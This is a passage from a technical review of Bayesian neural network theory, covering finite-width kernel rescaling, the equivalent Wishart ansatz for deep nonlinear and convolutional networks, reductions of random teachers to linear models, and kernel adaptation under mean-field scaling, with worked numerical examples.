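They also distinguish wide networks, with α below 1, from narrow ones, with α above 1. A wide network can fit every label by adjusting only its output weights, but a narrow one has fewer output weights than labels, so its hidden weights must change too. The learning curve has no kink at α = 1, but the two kinds respond differently to a very broad prior. With one hidden layer, the variance of a wide network's predictions grows without limit as g increases, though more slowly than the Gaussian process predicts. In a narrow network, the variance levels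 off.

*Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) gives exact formulas at T = 0 for any depth, any widths and any dataset with P no larger than d. The formulas contain Meijer G-functions, a family of special functions that includes the Bessel functions needed for one hidden layer. The paper then proves the limit at fixed load, recovering the equation for q that Li and Sompolinsky had derived by statistical mechanics.

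Their formulas also cover limits in which depth grows. If L, P and N all go to infinity while P/N and L/N go to zero, the posterior depends on the three numbers only through LP/N, which they call the effective depth. A network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 units and 100 examples has an effective depth of 1. For s = 4, the limiting formula multiplies this network's variance by 2.22, close to the 2.20 given by the equation for q at α = 0.1 and L = 10.

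Hanin and Zlokapa use these results to argue for deep networks. They compare architectures by their evidence, the probability density that a model assigns to the observed labels. At any fixed depth, the evidence is highest when the prior variance makes s equal to 1, and finding that variance requires the labels. A network with g = 1 and unlimited effective depth makes the same predictions without tuning. This is a better argument for using depth to get realistic error bars than for using it to reduce error. The mean prediction is the same at every depth, and the error of a single draw is lowest at the smallest possible variance, which is not the variance that maximises the evidence.

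### A nonlinear hidden layer

With nonlinear units, the hidden weights no longer appear in a simple Gaussian sum. Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, get around this with one approximation. Their starting point is equivalent to the characteristic function of the prior over outputs, which is the average of exp(−i Σ_μ r_μ f(x_μ)) for a list r of P dummy variables. The hidden units are independent under the prior, so the average factorises into N identical terms. Integrating out the output weight of one unit leaves

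⟨ exp(−z²/2) ⟩ with z = √(g/N) Σ_μ r_μ σ(h_μ)

where h_μ is the unit's weighted sum on example μ. For a single hidden unit, z is a sum over all P training examples. Pacelli and colleagues treat z as Gaussian. If σ(h) averages to zero, as it does for tanh and erf, the variance of z is rᵀKr/N, where K is now the NNGP kernel matrix of the nonlinear network. The average above becomes (1 + rᵀKr/N)^(−1/2), and the characteristic function of the outputs is

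( 1 + rᵀKr/N )^(−N/2)

This is exactly the characteristic function of a Gaussian process with kernel K and the random scale u from the linear network. The rest of the linear network's derivation carries over, including the action, the quadratic equation for q and the criterion on s. In this approximation, the activation affects the result only through K. Pacelli and colleagues found that the resulting formula followed measured errors on two image datasets. An activation with a nonzero average, such as ReLU, adds further terms to the action.

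The Gaussian step resembles a central limit theorem for correlated terms, since one hidden unit's responses to similar inputs are correlated. The Breuer–Major theorem and its extensions justify this step. They cover sums of nonlinear functions of correlated Gaussian variables if the correlations are weak enough. Pacelli and colleagues expect this to work for many activations and input distributions, at least while P is of order d. Photographs are often strongly correlated, so the theorem's conditions may not hold for them.

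The approximation also fails for some values of r. If all but one of the r_μ are zero, z is proportional to σ(h) for a single example. When σ is erf, σ(h) is bounded, so z cannot be Gaussian. The derivation assumes that such values of r contribute negligibly to the partition function. Pacelli and colleagues conjecture that their result for one hidden layer is exact in the proportional limit. Baglioni and colleagues (2026) still describe the Gaussian step as informally justified. Extending the argument to more than one nonlinear hidden layer requires further assumptions.

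### Student's t processes

Pacelli and colleagues point out that the characteristic function has the shape of a Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. This shape describes how the function depends on the dummy variables r, not how the outputs are distributed. The network's prior and a Student's t process are both Gaussian processes with a random scale, but the network's scale u is a chi-squared variable, up to a factor N, while the scale in a t process is the reciprocal of one. Large outputs are therefore exponentially rare under the network's prior, while in a t process their probability falls only as a power of their size.

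Both kinds of random scale let the labels change the predicted variance, which an ordinary Gaussian process with a fixed kernel does not allow. For a t process with N degrees of freedom and many examples, Bayes' rule multiplies the Gaussian process variance by

(1 + αs)/(1 + α)

This is also below 1 exactly when s is below 1. Brendan Tracey and David Wolpert had found that criterion for t processes in work on Bayesian optimisation, which uses such models to choose the next experiment.

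### First-order corrections in 1/N

Before these theories, the usual way to go beyond infinite width was to compute the first correction in 1/N while keeping P fixed. For one hidden layer, expanding the equation for q at small load gives

q ≈ 1 + α(s − 1)

The t process has the same first-order term. The three formulas separate as the load grows.

| Load α | s | q | First-order value | t process |
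|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | −2.75 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.23 | 1.30 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.90 | 16.00 | 3.50 |

The first-order formula gets the direction of the change right, but at a load of 5 it gives a negative variance when s is 0.25. The full solution always stays between 1 and s, and it moves from 1 to s as the load grows because the data increasingly determine the scale.

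First-order expansions can also describe the hidden layers themselves. Zavatone-Veth, Canatar and colleagues, in *Asymptotics of representation learning in finite Bayesian neural networks*, conjecture a general form for the correction to the average kernel of a hidden layer. For a linear network with g = 1, one output and low temperature, the average kernel of layer l is

G + (l/N)( yyᵀ − G )

where G is the matrix of input similarities x·x′/d. The hidden layers move away from the inputs' similarities and towards the labels' similarities, and the later layers move further. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues sampled linear networks with two hidden layers on 5,000 MNIST images. The measured shift fell like 1/N and was twice as large in the second layer as in the first.

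This shift differs from the rescaling by q, which multiplies the kernel by the same factor in every direction. Each entry of yyᵀ/N is tiny, but the entries all follow the pattern of the labels, so together they change the kernel by an amount of order P/N in the direction of y and by much less in most other directions. The rescaled kernel qK gives the right predictions after all the weights have been averaged over, but an experimenter measuring the hidden layer would find a different kernel.

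### Does training the hidden layer help?

A network with random features trains only its output weights and leaves its hidden weights at their random starting values. Such a network also has finite width, so an effect of width need not come from learning in the hidden layer. In *Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression*, Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan separate the effects of width and hidden-layer learning for linear networks. They use the replica method to average over independent Gaussian inputs and a linear target, which gives learning curves that depend on P, N and d but not on a particular dataset.

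Let the target have power 1, let V be the prior variance of the network's output, and leave out label noise. For P below d and one trained hidden layer, the error of a single draw at T = 0 is

(1 − P/d)(1 + qV), with s = 1/V

In the second bracket, the 1 comes from the mean prediction and qV comes from the variance. The following values are for d = 1,000, N = 250 and V = 4, which means that the expected output power under the prior is four times the target's.

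| Examples P | Infinite width | Trained hidden layer | Random hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.50 | 3.55 | 3.66 |
| 250 | 3.75 | 2.25 | diverges |
| 500 | 2.50 | 1.23 | 1.50 |
| 900 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 1.04 |

With random features, the error diverges at P = N, where the network has just enough output weights to fit every label. Training the hidden layer removes this divergence. But if the labels are noisy, the trained network's error still diverges at P = d, as the error of kernel regression does when P equals the number of modes.

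At small loads the two networks are hard to tell apart because their first-order corrections in 1/N are identical. At P = 100, the first-order formula gives 3.42 for both. In these linear models, the benefit of training the hidden layer appears only at order (P/N)², so a finite network's first-order improvement over the Gaussian process is not evidence that this training helped.

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also work out when a narrower network is better. Without label noise, a trained network should be as narrow as possible if V is above 1 and as wide as possible if V is below 1, which agrees with the criterion on s. Label noise of variance η raises the threshold on V to 1 + η/(1 − P/d). This threshold rises with P, so the best width can change along a single learning curve, from narrow at small P to wide as P approaches d. With random features, an intermediate width can be best. Simulations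 and separate calculations without replicas agree with the replica calculation, which is not a proof.

### Random teachers reduce to linear models

All these formulas either take the labels as given or assume a linear target. For a Bayes-optimal student with nonlinear units, the question is how much it is possible to learn from P examples when P, N and d grow in proportion.

Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023), in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, answer this for deep teachers with random Gaussian weights, odd activations and Gaussian inputs. Their replica calculation gives the same optimal error as a far simpler problem, in which the labels are a noisy linear function of the input:

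y = √ρ θ·x/√d + √ε_r ξ

Here θ is a vector of d standard Gaussian weights and ξ is standard Gaussian noise. The signal strength ρ is the power of the best linear approximation to the teacher. The rest of the teacher's output contributes to the noise variance ε_r, even if the teacher is deterministic. A proportional number of examples is too few to learn any of the nonlinear part, so that part acts as noise for the student.

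For one hidden layer of erf units with weight variance 1, independent standard Gaussian inputs and no label noise, the teacher's output has power 0.465. The linear part contributes ρ = 4/(3π) = 0.424 and the rest contributes ε_r = 0.040. Sollich's equation is exact for linear regression on many independent Gaussian inputs, so it gives the optimal learning curve. As a fraction of the teacher's power, the error of the mean prediction is 0.33 at P = d, 0.16 at P = 2d and 0.096 at P = 10d. It then levels off at 0.086, the nonlinear share of the power. With a second hidden layer of erf units, it levels off at 0.124.

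Cui and colleagues show that ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, reaches the optimal error if the penalty equals ε_r/ρ. Kernel regression also reaches the optimal error. Its best penalty can be negative because the nonlinear part of the kernel already acts as a penalty. For classification, the corresponding linear methods are not quite optimal. In an example with two hidden layers of tanh units, logistic regression came within about 0.0001 of the optimal error rate.

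The calculation relies on a Gaussian assumption similar to that of Pacelli and colleagues, but better justified. By the Nishimori identity, a student drawn from the posterior has the same statistics as the random teacher, and existing theorems about random weights cover a single hidden layer of such a network. Cui and colleagues still had to conjecture that several posterior draws are jointly Gaussian and that no hidden unit of the student aligns with a unit of the teacher.

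*Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* later proved the equivalence. The proof removes one hidden layer at a time, gradually replacing the last layer with a linear one plus Gaussian noise and bounding the change in ln Z along the way. Two facts keep the change small. The hidden activations for different random inputs stay nearly orthogonal from layer to layer, and ln Z per example barely varies between datasets. For the information that each example provides about the teacher, the difference between the deep network and the linear model is at most a constant times

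( 1 + √(P/n) + P/n ) / √n

where n is the smallest of d and the hidden widths. When P is proportional to n, the bound shrinks like 1/√n. It still goes to zero if P grows faster than n, as long as P grows more slowly than n^(3/2). For n = 10,000, the expression is 0.03 at P = 10,000 and 1.1 at P = 1,000,000. The optimal test errors also become equal in the limit, but the theorem gives no rate for them.

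The theorem requires independent standard Gaussian inputs, a matched student and an odd activation with bounded first and second derivatives, so it covers tanh and erf but not ReLU. It compares two separate problems, each with its own teacher and labels, so it doesn't by itself establish how a linear model would perform on the deep teacher's labels. Cui and colleagues derived, partly by heuristic arguments, that ridge regression is optimal on those labels.

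The criterion on s leads to the same conclusion. When teachers are drawn at random from the student's prior, the average covariance of the labels is exactly K, so s and q are both close to 1 and a finite network does no better than its Gaussian process. Finite width matters in the proportional regime only if the labels differ from typical outputs of the student's prior, as the labels of real images may. With more data, a finite network could also do better because the nonlinear part should become learnable once P is of order d², comparable to the number of the teacher's weights.

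## How are the predictions extended to deep nonlinear and convolutional networks?

With one nonlinear hidden layer, finite width multiplies the NNGP kernel by a single number q. This result is hard to extend to more layers because each layer's kernel is a random matrix that depends nonlinearly on the kernel of the layer below.

Let C_l be the P × P kernel that the units of hidden layer l actually produce on the training inputs:

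C_l = (g/N) Σᵢ σ(hᵢ) σ(hᵢ)ᵀ

The vector hᵢ contains the weighted sums that enter unit i of that layer, one for each training input. Given C_{l−1}, these vectors are independent and Gaussian under the prior, with covariance C_{l−1}. The average of C_l is therefore Φ(C_{l−1}), where Φ is one step of the NNGP recursion without biases. The kernels C₁, …, C_L form a chain that starts from the fixed matrix K₀ of input similarities, and given C_L, the network's outputs are Gaussian with covariance C_L.

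Computing Z requires averaging exp(−½ rᵀC_L r) over this chain, where r is a list of P dummy variables. With linear units, Φ(C) is gC and rᵀC_{l−1}r is a sum of squared Gaussians, one for each unit of layer l−1, so the same integral repeats at every layer. With nonlinear units, rᵀΦ(C_{l−1})r depends on the individual entries of C_{l−1}. For 1,000 training examples, each layer's matrix has about half a million distinct entries.

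### Two earlier approaches

Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so Φ(cK) = cΦ(K). A change in the overall scale of one layer's kernel thus reaches the output unaltered. On this basis, Li and Sompolinsky guessed that their theory of linear networks would still work with the ReLU kernel in place of the linear one. At zero temperature, the equation for q keeps its form:

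1 − q = α( 1 − s/q^L ), with s = yᵀK_L⁻¹y / P

where K_L is now the ReLU kernel for L hidden layers. The guess agreed reasonably well with sampled networks of up to about five hidden layers.

But the scaling property does not justify it. Random fluctuations change a kernel's shape (the relative sizes of its entries) as well as its overall scale, and Φ acts nonlinearly on changes of shape. Li and Sompolinsky expected problems in deep networks because the infinite-width kernel loses information about the inputs as layers are added. A finite network should then change the kernel's shape too, and the network's behaviour might depend on statistics that no kernel contains. Even with one hidden layer, their equation fails to predict a peak in the error as width varies, where P is close to Nd and the network can only just fit its labels.

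Pacelli and colleagues worked forward from the inputs instead. They assumed that the weighted sums in layer l follow a mixture of Gaussians described by l numbers, which leads to a nested kernel:

K̃_l = q_l Φ(K̃_{l−1}), with K̃₀ = K₀

Each q_l comes from minimising an action. For ReLU, rescaling the input to Φ rescales its output by the same factor, so the final kernel is q₁q₂⋯q_L K_L. Erf saturates, so rescaling an early layer changes the shape of the final kernel. For example, if two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and g = 1, two erf layers lower the correlation to 0.45 at infinite width, but to 0.41 with q₁ = 4. In this theory, the mean prediction of a deep erf network therefore depends on width even at T = 0.

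The theorems behind the one-layer result apply to sums of functions of Gaussian variables. In the second layer, the weighted sums are Gaussian only when C₁ is fixed, but C₁ is random. Pacelli and colleagues handle this with an assumption that they call similar in spirit to the Gaussian approximations used for random-feature models. According to Baglioni and colleagues, neither paper has a convincing argument for more than one nonlinear hidden layer.

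### The equivalent Wishart ansatz

Baglioni and colleagues replace both approaches with a single assumption about the random kernels. Let G₁, …, G_N be independent Gaussian vectors with mean zero and covariance V. The matrix

R = (1/N) Σᵢ GᵢGᵢᵀ

is a Wishart matrix with mean V and N degrees of freedom. For any fixed list r, the products r·Gᵢ are independent Gaussians with variance rᵀVr, and so

rᵀRr = u rᵀVr

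where u is the average of N squared standard Gaussians, which is a chi-squared variable divided by N. Its distribution does not depend on r or V. In a linear network, C_l is exactly a Wishart matrix with mean gC_{l−1}, and this is why each layer contributes one random factor u and nothing else.

For a nonlinear network, let M_l be the result of applying Φ to C_l another L − l times. This is the kernel the network would have if the layers above l were infinitely wide, so M_L = C_L and M₀ is the NNGP kernel K_L. The equivalent Wishart ansatz is the assumption that, for given C_{l−1}, M_l fluctuates like a Wishart matrix with mean M_{l−1} and N degrees of freedom. This mean is exact for the last layer and correct up to terms of order 1/N for the others, so the main assumption is the Wishart form of the fluctuations.

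Applying the Wishart property once per layer gives

rᵀC_L r = u_L rᵀM_{L−1} r = u_L u_{L−1} rᵀM_{L−2} r = … = Q rᵀK_L r

with Q = u₁u₂⋯u_L. Any network satisfies this chain of equalities if we define each u_l as the ratio of two successive terms. The ansatz adds that the ratios are independent, that each is a chi-squared variable divided by N, and that their distribution is the same for every r. The prior over outputs is then a Gaussian process with kernel K_L and a random overall scale Q, exactly as in a deep linear network but with the nonlinear kernel.

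"Equivalent" here means that the kernels need not be Wishart matrices. The ratios only have to behave like chi-squared variables for the lists r that dominate Z. The ansatz also differs from treating the weighted sums in every layer as Gaussian, which would give the NNGP limit again. For ReLU, it leads to the equation that Li and Sompolinsky had guessed. For erf, it disagrees with the nested kernel because all L factors multiply the final K_L without changing its shape.

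ReLU outputs have a positive average, which adds a term mmᵀ to the kernel, where m lists the average activation on each training input. A Wishart matrix built from vectors with nonzero mean would describe this better, but it needs more order parameters. Pacelli and colleagues had derived an action with these extra parameters and presented it as a correction to the earlier ReLU theory. Baglioni and colleagues argue that the correction vanishes when P and N are large, because mmᵀ has an eigenvalue of order P. Lists r with a sizeable component along m then contribute almost nothing to Z, and the average activation matters only through K_L. This holds only if a finite fraction of the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance exceed the temperature. They found small differences between the two versions of the theory only at P of about 50.

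### The action and its minimum

With L random factors in place of L random matrices, Z is an integral over u₁, …, u_L of exp(−NS/2), where

S = Σ_l ( u_l − ln u_l ) + (α/P) [ ln det( I + QK_L/T ) + yᵀ( QK_L + T I )⁻¹y ]

The first sum comes from the prior and the bracket comes from the data, as in the one-layer action (L = 1).

When N is large, the integral concentrates at the minimum of S. Let η_μ be the eigenvalues of the matrix K_L and ŷ_μ the components of the labels along its eigenvectors. Setting the derivatives of S to zero gives, for every layer,

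1 − u_l = (α/P) Σ_μ [ Qη_μ/(Qη_μ + T) − Qη_μ ŷ_μ²/(Qη_μ + T)² ]

The right-hand side is the same for every layer, so all the u_l equal a single value q, and Q = q^L. The solution is unique, and computing it takes negligible time compared with sampling a network. If the layers have different widths N_l, the product N_l(1 − u_l) is the same for every layer, so u_l is furthest from 1 in the narrowest layer.

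Predictions follow from the Gaussian process formulas with kernel QK_L. Finite width has the same kinds of effect as with one hidden layer. It changes the mean prediction only by changing the effective temperature from T to T/Q, and at T = 0 its only effect is to multiply the variance by Q.

### Zero temperature and load 1

At T = 0 the condition for the minimum is the equation for q given above. At load 1 it has the same solution as for linear networks:

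Q = s^(L/(L+1))

Here, however, s changes with depth because K_L does.

As an example, a ReLU network with g = 2 is trained on P mutually orthogonal inputs of equal norm, half labeled +1 and half labeled −1. If the kernel is scaled so that its diagonal entries are 1, its off-diagonal entries all equal c, the correlation that two orthogonal inputs acquire after L layers. Since the labels sum to zero, y is an eigenvector of K_L with eigenvalue 1 − c, and s = 1/(1 − c). For a new input orthogonal to all the training inputs, the mean prediction is zero, and the Gaussian process variance is close to 1 − c when P is large.

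| Hidden layers | s | Q at load 1 | Variance at infinite width | Variance at load 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47 | 1.21 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 1.57 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2.53 | 2.01 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 7.78 | 6.46 | 0.13 | 0.83 |

The infinitely wide network's predictive variance shrinks with depth, although the network has no information about the new input. Its prior increasingly favours nearly constant functions, which fit the labels poorly. This poor fit makes s large, which increases the scale of the finite network's kernel, so the finite network's variance hardly changes with depth.

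Deeper finite networks also depart from the infinite-width limit at smaller loads. For s = 4, Q is halfway from 1 to its final value of 4 at a load of 2.5 with one hidden layer and 0.16 with ten. For large L, this halfway load falls like 1/L, and Baglioni and colleagues conclude that Lα controls the size of finite-width effects.

The kernel is multiplied by the product of the layers' factors, so a correction can remain even when each factor approaches 1. At load 1 and fixed s, each factor is s^(1/(L+1)), which tends to 1 as L grows, while the product tends to s. Pacelli and colleagues solved their equations for ReLU and found that each layer's factor approaches 1 by about 30 layers. They expected very deep networks to return to an uncorrected kernel, but this does not follow from the individual factors alone.

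### Why rare networks matter

At N = 200, each u_l has a standard deviation of only 0.1 under the prior, so a value of 2 is ten standard deviations from the mean. The posterior can still concentrate there because the data term in the exponent grows with P and therefore with N. Labels can thus shift the posterior to kernels that are exponentially rare under the prior, so a theory that gets only the mean and variance of the fluctuations right will fail.

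The probability that u_l is near x falls like exp(−N I(x)), where I is called the rate function. For a chi-squared variable divided by N,

I(x) = ½ ( x − 1 − ln x )

The rate function for the product Q is L I(Q^(1/L)), because the most likely way to reach a given Q is for all the layers to deviate equally. With one layer and N = 200, the probability of a value near 2 is about e^(−31). A Gaussian with the same variance would give e^(−50), which is more than 10⁸ times smaller.

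Baglioni and colleagues tested this rate function on networks drawn from the prior, without any labels. For a fixed r, they measured Q as the ratio of rᵀC_L r to rᵀK_L r, at load 1 with P between 50 and 500. The inputs were MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs or Gaussian noise. Ordinary sampling would never reach the tails, so they reweighted the prior by powers of Q, moved outwards in small steps and combined the results to estimate the rate function.

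For linear networks, the assumed rate function is exact. For nonlinear ones, the measured curves were clearly steeper below Q = 1 than above it, as the ansatz predicts, and far from the Gaussian parabola on both sides. Erf networks with three and five layers came close to the prediction. On both image datasets, the left side of their curves matched the prediction and the right side was slightly above it, so large values of Q are somewhat rarer than the ansatz implies. On Gaussian inputs, the agreement was nearly exact. ReLU networks deviated more. At three and five layers, their measured curves were below the prediction on both sides, so large fluctuations in either direction are more common than the ansatz predicts.

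The discrepancies grow with depth, and for ReLU they do not seem to disappear as P and N increase. So the ansatz is probably only an approximation for deep ReLU networks, even in the proportional limit. When Baglioni and colleagues examined the layers of a five-layer network separately, they again found good agreement for erf and systematic deviations for ReLU. In a simple model where each layer's rate function is off by a constant factor, the product's rate function is off by the harmonic mean of those factors, so the errors from layers that are too stiff and layers that are too soft partly cancel.

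A test at fixed r cannot cover every r that enters Z, and the ansatz is badly wrong for some of them. Suppose every pair of inputs has the same positive correlation, the activation is erf, and all entries of r are equal. Then rᵀC₁r depends on each hidden unit's average output over the dataset. That average can't exceed 1 in size, so u has a maximum, but a chi-squared variable doesn't. Baglioni and colleagues show that at positive temperature this direction contributes only about ln P to ln Z, while the other P − 1 directions contribute an amount proportional to P. The error is harmless in this example, even when all the labels are equal, but nobody has shown that such directions are always negligible.

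### Several outputs

A network with D outputs, such as one for each class of image, has a D × D matrix Q in place of the scalar. At infinite width, different outputs are independent under the prior and share the kernel K_L. At finite width they share the same hidden units too, and the ansatz gives the covariance between output a at input x and output b at input x′ as

Q_ab K_L(x, x′)

To derive this for one hidden layer, we average over the P × P Wishart kernel, which leaves the determinant of a P × P matrix to the power −N/2. The identity det(I + AB) = det(I + BA) turns this into the determinant of a D × D matrix to the same power. Averaging over a D × D Wishart matrix with mean I gives the same expression. Each further layer adds another such Wishart matrix to the product that forms Q. The result is exact for linear units.

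At T = 0, the matrix Q cancels from the mean prediction, just as the scalar did, but it affects how the outputs scatter. Let S_ab = y_aᵀK_L⁻¹y_b / P, where y_a lists the labels for output a. The minimizing Q has the same eigenvectors as S, and each of its eigenvalues obeys the scalar equation with s replaced by the corresponding eigenvalue of S. For example, if two outputs have identical labels with s = 1, in a network with one hidden layer and load 0.5, the eigenvalues of S are 2 and 0 and those of Q are 1.28 and 0.5. The two outputs of a posterior draw then have correlation 0.44 at a new input, whereas at infinite width they would scatter independently.

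The ansatz concerns the prior over outputs, so it also applies to losses other than squared error. For the cross-entropy loss that classifiers usually minimise, the integral over outputs is no longer Gaussian, so Baglioni and colleagues approximate it by a Gaussian around the most probable outputs.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, to a patch of the image at each of p positions. Each filter produces one channel, and the number of channels A plays the role of the width. Let κ_ij(x, x′) be the one-layer NNGP kernel between the patch at position i of image x and the patch at position j of image x′. With one hidden layer, a separate output weight for every channel and position, and infinitely many channels, the network's kernel is the average of κ_ii over positions. It compares each patch only with the patch at the same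 place in the other image. With finitely many channels, the kernel becomes

K̃(x, x′) = (1/p) Σᵢⱼ Q_ij κ_ij(x, x′)

where Q is a p × p matrix, again a Wishart matrix with mean I under the prior. Baglioni and colleagues credit this local kernel renormalisation to a 2025 paper by Aiudi, Pacelli and others, and obtain it from the ansatz as a special case.

With linear units, the formula follows from the shortcut that worked for fully connected networks. Hold the output weights a_ci fixed, where c is the channel and i the position. The output is then a weighted sum of the Gaussian filter weights, and its covariance has the form above with

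Q_ij = (1/A) Σ_c a_ci a_cj / g

The terms with different i and j appear because the same filter acts at both positions. If each position had its own filter, these terms would vanish, leaving only one scale factor per position. Pacelli (2023), in *A data-agnostic statistical mechanics approach for studying deep neural networks*, argues that this mechanism lets shallow convolutional networks learn features at finite width, and that shallow fully connected networks and networks without shared filters lack it.

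Because Q reweights parts of the kernel separately, it no longer cancels from the mean prediction at T = 0. Suppose that images have two patches, the activation is erf, and the network has seen one image, with patches A and B and label 1. Assume that different patches are orthogonal and that each has kernel value 1 with itself. At infinite width, the prediction for a new image that shares only patch A, in the same place, is 0.5. If the labels of a larger dataset had moved Q to

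Q₁₁ = 1.5, Q₂₂ = 0.5, Q₁₂ = Q₂₁ = 0.4

the prediction would be 0.75, and for an image that shares only patch B it would be 0.25. An image with patch A in the second position would get 0.2 instead of 0, because the off-diagonal entry lets the network recognise a patch that has moved. In the experiments of Baglioni and colleagues, the mean predictions of finite convolutional networks for individual images did differ appreciably from the infinite-width ones.

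With more convolutional layers, the ansatz alone is not enough, because each layer sums blocks of the kernel below, one for each offset within the filter, and this sum does not fluctuate like a Wishart matrix even if the units are linear. Baglioni and colleagues therefore apply the ansatz before adding the blocks. For an activation with zero mean, such as erf, they also replace Φ with entry-by-entry multiplication by the ratio Φ(Z)/Z, fixed at its infinite-width value. This second approximation becomes exact for linear units, where the ratio is constant. For ReLU, the ratio diverges when Z is zero, so they treat the average activation separately.

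The resulting Q has one row and one column for every path through the filters, from a position in the last hidden layer down to a position in the first. If a 2 × 2 filter maps a 3 × 3 grid onto a 2 × 2 grid, there are 16 such paths to nine positions, and Q has 136 independent entries. Two paths that end at the same position count separately because they can pass through different nonlinearities.

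The number of order parameters rises quickly with depth and with the number of outputs. For a network with three convolutional layers and ten classes, the minimisation involved 756 variables, more than the 500 training images. The saddle-point approximation, which replaces an integral by its value at the minimum, is safe when the number of variables stays fixed as P grows, so it is doubtful at this size. A linear version of the same network had more variance in its predictions than the theory implied. The Wishart distributions are exact for linear units, and Baglioni and colleagues attribute the gap to the saddle-point approximation.

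## How do theories treat hidden layers that adapt to the task?

A hidden layer adapts to a task when its kernel C, the matrix of similarities between its responses to the P training inputs, gains structure that follows the labels. Two images of the same class then produce more similar responses than they would under the prior, and two images of different classes produce less similar ones. A common measure of this is the alignment

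yᵀCy / ( |y|² ‖C‖ )

where ‖C‖² is the sum of C's squared entries. The alignment is 1 when C is proportional to yyᵀ. Multiplying C by a number leaves it unchanged, so a theory that only rescales the NNGP kernel can't describe this kind of learning.

### Standard and mean-field scaling

How much a wide network's hidden layers adapt to the task depends on the size of its outputs under the prior. In standard scaling, typical outputs are of order one, like the labels. In mean-field scaling, also called μP, they are smaller by a factor of √N, where N is the width. With N = 100 and K(x, x) = 1, prior outputs have a standard deviation of 0.1, so a label of 1 is ten standard deviations from the mean. Networks that fit such labels are therefore rare under the prior, and the most probable of them differ from typical prior networks in their hidden units as well as their output weights.

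Under mean-field scaling, the temperature T has to shrink along with the prior outputs. If T stayed fixed, noise would account for the labels under the posterior, and the mean prediction would go to zero. *From Kernels to Features* (Rubin, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) treats standard and mean-field scaling together by giving the output weights a variance proportional to N^(−γ) and setting T = T₀N^(1−γ). Standard scaling is γ = 1, with T fixed, and mean-field scaling is γ = 2, with T = T₀/N.

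### The kernel equations for one hidden layer

In mean-field scaling with P fixed, the posterior concentrates on the C that minimises

γ(C) + ½ yᵀ(C + T₀I)⁻¹y

as Papagiannouli and colleagues prove for T₀ = 1. (Here γ is again the prior's cost for moving C away from the NNGP kernel K, not the exponent above.)

To find this C we need γ(C) explicitly. Let h list the weighted sums that enter one hidden unit on the P training inputs. Large-deviation theory gives

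γ(C) = max over A of { tr(AC) − ln⟨exp( g σ(h)ᵀAσ(h) )⟩ }

where A is a symmetric P × P matrix and the average is over the prior, in which h is Gaussian with covariance K₀. The maximising A is also the derivative of γ with respect to C. Setting the derivative of the whole objective to zero therefore gives

A = ½ aaᵀ, with a = (C + T₀I)⁻¹y

The condition for the maximum over A supplies the second equation:

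C = g ⟨σ(h)σ(h)ᵀ⟩, averaged over p(h) ∝ exp{ −½ hᵀK₀⁻¹h + (g/2)( aᵀσ(h) )² }

The two equations must hold simultaneously. One can start from C = K, compute a, use a to reweight the hidden units, recompute C and repeat, although this simple iteration may not converge.

The vector a is the misfit of the mean prediction on the training examples, divided by T₀. The labels affect the hidden layer only through a. A hidden unit becomes more probable if its responses across the training set correlate, positively or negatively, with the remaining misfit. If all the labels are zero, a is zero and C stays equal to K.

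In standard scaling the data terms lack the factor N, and the same steps give

A = (1/2N) [ aaᵀ − (C + T I)⁻¹ ], with a = (C + T I)⁻¹y

Because of the factor 1/N, the adaptation vanishes as N grows with P fixed. When P grows in proportion to N, the kernel can still change by order one in the direction of the labels, as in the first-order expansion for linear networks. The second term in the bracket comes from the scatter of posterior draws, which is of order one in standard scaling and negligible in mean-field scaling.

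### Six examples in a linear network

With linear units, p(h) stays Gaussian and the mean-field equations reduce to C⁻¹ = K⁻¹ − aaᵀ. At T₀ = 0 the solution is

C = K + yyᵀ/Q, with Q = ½ [ 1 + √(1 + 4yᵀK⁻¹y) ]

For six orthogonal inputs with K = I, three labeled +1 and three labeled −1, yᵀK⁻¹y = 6 and Q = 3. The hidden responses to any two inputs are uncorrelated under the prior, but under the posterior they have correlation 0.25 if the labels agree and −0.25 if they differ. The kernel's alignment with the labels rises from 0.41 to 0.80. Its eigenvalue in the direction of the labels triples, while the other five are unchanged. This happens at infinite width, where a network with standard scaling would not adapt at all.

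*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) solves the deep linear case. For orthogonal inputs, the eigenvalue in the label direction grows by the same factor r at every layer, where r = 1 + |y|²/r^L at T₀ = 0. With three hidden layers, the six examples above give eigenvalues of 1.89, 3.57 and 6.75, so the last layer adapts most. Sampled networks of width 1,024 closely followed the theory's predictions.

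### Theories that solve for the kernels

For nonlinear units, the average over p(h) is an integral over P variables with no closed form, and the theories differ mainly in how they handle it. One approach, which Helias and colleagues credit to Inbar Seroussi, Gadi Naveh and Zohar Ringel (2023), approximates p(h) by a Gaussian with an adjustable covariance. The layers then influence each other only through their kernels.

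Fischer, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks*, start from the fluctuations of the kernels in a finite network. One set of equations carries the kernels forward from the inputs, and another carries an error signal back from the labels. To leading order, the shift in one entry of C is a weighted sum over the entries of A. The weights are prior covariances between products of two hidden responses, so each involves four training inputs, and 80 examples give 41 million combinations before symmetry reduces the number. In a network with three hidden layers, they found that shrinking only the output strengthened the adaptation of every layer. Fischer (2025), in *Mechanics of deep neural networks beyond the Gaussian limit*, connects the theory to the critical line between order and chaos. Kernel fluctuations grow near that line, which widens the range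 of kernels available to the posterior, but the network's other scales also matter, and there is a trade-off between them and the fluctuations.

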